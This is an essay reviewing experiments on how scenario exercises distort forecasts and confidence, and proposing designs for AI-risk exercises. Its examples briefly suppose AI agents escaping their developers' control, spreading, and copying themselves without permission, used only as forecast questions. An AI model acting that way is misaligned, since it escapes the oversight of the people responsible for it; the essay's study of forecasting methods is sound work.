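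The exercise most harmed the judgement of the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily see the case for opposing outcomes. In the rest of the study they forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, but in this exercise the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the odd possibilities and so avoided this error. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, and that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen.

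Facilitators often end such an exercise by scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The foxes' forecasts were still less accurate after this step than before the exercise, and no better than the hedgehogs'. Scaling may not help because it can leave an estimate too high. Suppose an official puts the chance that AI agents escape and spread by 2030 at 20 per cent, and the chance that they don't at 80. The official then considers four routes to an outbreak, finds each believable, and gives each 15 per cent. The chance of an outbreak is now 60 per cent and the chance of no outbreak is still 80, for a total of 140. Dividing by 1.4 gives 43 per cent for an outbreak and 57 for no outbreak, so the official's estimate of the danger has more than doubled without any new evidence.

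The experts may deserve less criticism. Quebec voted to stay in Canada in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so raising the odds of a break-up was hardly foolish. Two topics are also a small sample, and if Canada had split, the same exercise might have appeared to improve accuracy. But probabilities that add up to 1.58 are wrong whatever happens. The defence that an outcome nearly happened also needs care, since Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often used it for their own mistakes and almost never for other people's.

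### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

Forecasters are overconfident when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies, or when the ranges they give are too narrow. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students.

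In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they became less confident. In a 1996 study, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social trends over five decades, including the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that read none.

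Phadnis and colleagues suggest two explanations for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so something else, such as answering a second time, might have widened the ranges. The MBA students also knew more about their subject than the undergraduates did about theirs. Neither experiment tested whether this difference mattered, but people who know little about Chicago's murder rate may treat a story about it as information, whereas managers reading about their own industry may notice what they had overlooked.

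In the third study, by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), using scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described differently. The students also said their decisions were better, but people who have just put effort into a method may well say so whether or not it helped.

### Transport experts before and after

Phadnis and colleagues studied working experts instead of students. They ran workshops in the United States for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency, all of which wanted advice on investments such as highways, rail lines and ports. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics. Before the workshops at the state department and the port, each expert looked 30 years ahead and said whether the organisation should make each investment and how sure they were.

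Each expert then read one of three or four scenarios, assigned partly at random. On the day, each group of 10 to 15 discussed its own scenario, and its members divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They answered the questionnaire again, heard from the other groups after lunch, and answered it a third time.

The scenarios changed many of the experts' individual judgements but left their overall confidence almost unchanged. Between the first and last questionnaires, 189 of 343 judgements (55 per cent) changed at the state department and 198 of 285 (69.5 per cent) changed at the port. Average confidence at the port was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 means certainty. The state department's experts called 46 per cent of their judgements "highly certain" both times, but their recommendations against investing rose from 20 to 27 per cent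 of the total.

Experts' advice tended to follow the scenario they had read. Among the judgements that changed after the morning session at the port, 63 per cent of those about investments that suited the scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent overall. For investments that the scenario made wasteful, 69 per cent of the changed judgements became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been certain from the start changed the smallest share of their judgements, 37 per cent compared with 71 per cent for everyone at the port.

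The federal agency's 27 experts had to choose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for a whole category.

| Option | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry out specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
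| 4. Allocate funds to the category (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Half the recommendations still favoured the least flexible option. The researchers suggest that the poor state of American infrastructure may have made immediate building look sensible in any future.

None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed advice from everyone they had invited. Some experts would probably have changed their answers over a few days anyway, so 55 and 69.5 per cent are best read as upper limits on the scenarios' effect. Random changes would not explain why the advice moved towards the scenario, but the researchers decided which investments suited a scenario by counting the group's votes, including each expert's own. Someone who had argued for a rail line could therefore have helped both to classify it as suited to the scenario and to produce the more favourable judgement.

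Experts may also have moved towards flexible investments because they had learned that the organisers valued flexibility. They could see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and the facilitators had led a discussion of which investments were useful in every scenario. Even if the change was sincere, the study did not measure whether the new choices were better, and nobody knows whether they will be, since the plans run for 30 years.

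### Training forecasters for 45 minutes

Researchers can test accuracy when the questions resolve within months. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that Tetlock and his co-workers ran in the tournament. They randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training, and also to work alone, alone with access to others' forecasts, or in teams. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

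Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them to avoid the errors that Tetlock's Canadian exercise had produced, which were predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 1. Probability training taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and avoid overconfidence.

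In the tournament's first year, scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. Both differences were statistically significant. Both kinds of training also reduced overconfidence. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made the forecasts. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every outcome, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2, and someone who always says 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

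| Group and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped most in the first week, when people knew least about a question. It made no difference in the middle weeks, and in the last week teams that had it did slightly worse than untrained teams. This pattern is only suggestive, because Mellers and colleagues tested the two kinds of training together in each period, but it would make sense if imagining possibilities is most useful before much news has come out.

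The ranking of the two kinds of training is less certain than it first appeared. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed 384 people from the same year who had each answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved scores by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The organisers combined the two in the second year, so the tournament cannot show how long the benefit of scenario training alone would have lasted.

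Data from the fourth year suggest which techniques may have helped. Trained forecasters could mark which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes (similar past cases) had the best average score, 0.17, against 0.49 for untrained forecasters (lower is better). Forecasts that considered "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" averaged 0.40, and statistical analysis found no clear benefit from that principle. But forecasters chose the principles themselves, and questions with good comparison classes may simply have been easier.

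Training did not help forecasters anticipate one surprise in 2011. They were asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about what someone would score by saying 15 per cent throughout. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, which was slightly better (lower is better). This one result doesn't count against the method, since events with a 20 per cent chance should happen a fifth of the time.

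### When a best case and a worst case made forecasts worse

Reading someone else's scenarios can do harm. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students received 20 weeks of past demand figures for each of six phones and tablets. They forecast the next week's demand, said how sure they were, and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products. Some students, chosen at random, received only the figures. Others also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded either mildly or strongly.

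The researchers had generated the figures as random variation around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Average chance of having enough of a product | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

The scenarios made both the forecasts and the production decisions worse. People tend to give too much weight to the latest figure in a series, and the scenarios strengthened this habit. After a good week, students apparently believed the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one, and after a bad week they did the opposite, so seeing both did not balance their judgement.

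The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. The students' answers implied that demand usually varied by about 5 or 6 units, whether the true figure was 12.5 or 25. Even so, students who received scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5 on average. Positive feedback from participants is therefore weak evidence that an exercise helped them.

The experiment was a hard test for scenarios because the stories contained no information about demand. A story about a supplier dispute sounded relevant, but the researchers had fixed average demand at 125 regardless. In business, such a story might be true and important. The result shows how people can misuse an uninformative scenario, and a ministry could easily be relying on one without knowing it.

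### What carries over to advanced AI

None of these experiments used an AI scenario or a game, so applying their results to AI exercises takes judgement. The conjunction effect and the inflated totals are the most likely to carry over, because they occurred among professional analysts and political experts and depend more on how people judge stories than on the subject. They may be worse in exercises about advanced AI, because there are few past cases that could help correct an inflated estimate.

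The transport workshops are the closest match to a policy exercise because they involved practitioners, real options and a horizon of decades. They suggest that people who work through one future come to favour options that suit it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions, players reconsider their first recommendation only after learning that the attacker is an AI. Their revised advice will suit an AI attacker, so it is weak evidence of what they should have recommended before they knew.

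The accuracy results carry over least to AI risk. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and their writers had chosen events they thought between 10 and 90 per cent likely. Forecasters received scores and could learn from them. Questions about losing control of AI may concern much less likely events, and nobody will score the answers for years. The principle associated with the best scores, looking for similar past cases, is also the hardest to apply to AI.

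Researchers can score some forecasts over decades. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions that Tetlock first put to experts in 1988 and 1997 and that could not be fully answered until 2022. To give forecasters a fair chance, the study covered only things that change slowly and for known reasons, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. By contrast, AI capabilities have changed quickly, and experts dispute the causes.

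Warnings against predicting too much change may not apply to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so an exercise that raised their estimates would have made them more accurate. But a method that raises people's estimates of whatever they imagine would also have raised them for a technology that was about to stall. Any gain in accuracy would therefore be luck, and the same method may mislead people next time.

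None of these experiments involved a game. The transport experts came closest, since they argued in groups, but nobody played a president or faced an opponent. A player may remember a crisis more vividly than a reader does, which could lead the player to overestimate its probability even more. Players also see plans fail, which might usefully reduce their confidence. Intelligence Rising's facilitators grew more worried, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of these effects was responsible, or whether the facilitators had simply followed the news.

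### Designing exercises to limit the damage

A ministry can keep its officials from fixing on one story by using several scenarios, including at least one, just as detailed, in which the danger never arrives. If the official who thought of four routes to an outbreak had also thought of four ways for the world to stay quiet, and had given each of the quiet ones 30 per cent, the totals would have been 60 per cent for an outbreak and 120 for no outbreak. Scaled to add up to 100, they would have put the outbreak at 33 per cent instead of 43. That is still above the original 20, so balancing the scenarios reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

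Goodwin and colleagues' students showed that giving everyone both scenarios isn't enough. The researchers suggest appointing a devil's advocate to make sure each scenario is considered, or having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic ones. The transport workshops similarly had each group work through one scenario in the morning, and the groups compared results after lunch. The researchers also suggest asking people to write their own scenarios, which some earlier research found to reduce overconfidence.

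Facilitators should also collect estimates privately and in writing before and after the session. The question should cover a whole class of events, such as any AI agent spreading outside its developer's control by 2030, rather than the exact script. Its wording and format must stay the same, because a change such as switching from percentages to odds could easily shift the estimates more than the exercise does.

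To separate the effect of the session from ordinary changes of mind, organisers can ask the same questions twice before it, a few days apart. If 40 per cent of answers change between those two occasions and 55 per cent change across the session, most of the change across the session is unrelated to the scenario. This method takes each participant a few minutes and nobody has to miss the exercise, so the transport agencies could have used it too.

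Checking that probabilities add up to 1 catches the most obvious error, but it works better if people start from the total. The official would first estimate the chance of any outbreak, then divide it among the routes, keeping a share for routes nobody has described. That share needs deliberate attention. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several important causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" far too little.

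If an official's total is still higher after the exercise, the facilitator can ask what the official learned. Learning that the water system can't run by hand is a reason to change the damage estimate, but if the scenario only seems more real, the official has reason to return to the earlier figure. A ministry can also ask for probabilities from people who did not take part. This is similar to Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to separate the people who write catastrophe scenarios from the underwriters who price them.

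Exercises should keep a separate record of participants' choices. Participants can write down what they would recommend before and after the script reveals the culprit, and note which scenarios each recommendation would suit. Facilitators can then see whether the group moved towards measures that work in several scenarios or only towards those that fit the last one it played.

The organisations that run AI exercises could test most of this. They could randomly assign some groups to play a scenario, others to read it, and others to answer the questions before doing either. Everyone would forecast whether certain events will happen within a year, such as a company reporting that an agent copied itself without permission, and would choose among the same policy options. If playing helped as much as scenario training did in Chang and colleagues' sample, researchers would need about 60 people in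 each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, provided each person answered more than 30 questions. RAND's sessions usually have about 13 players, so 60 people would fill five. The test would need more people than that, because players in the same room influence one another, so their answers are not independent.
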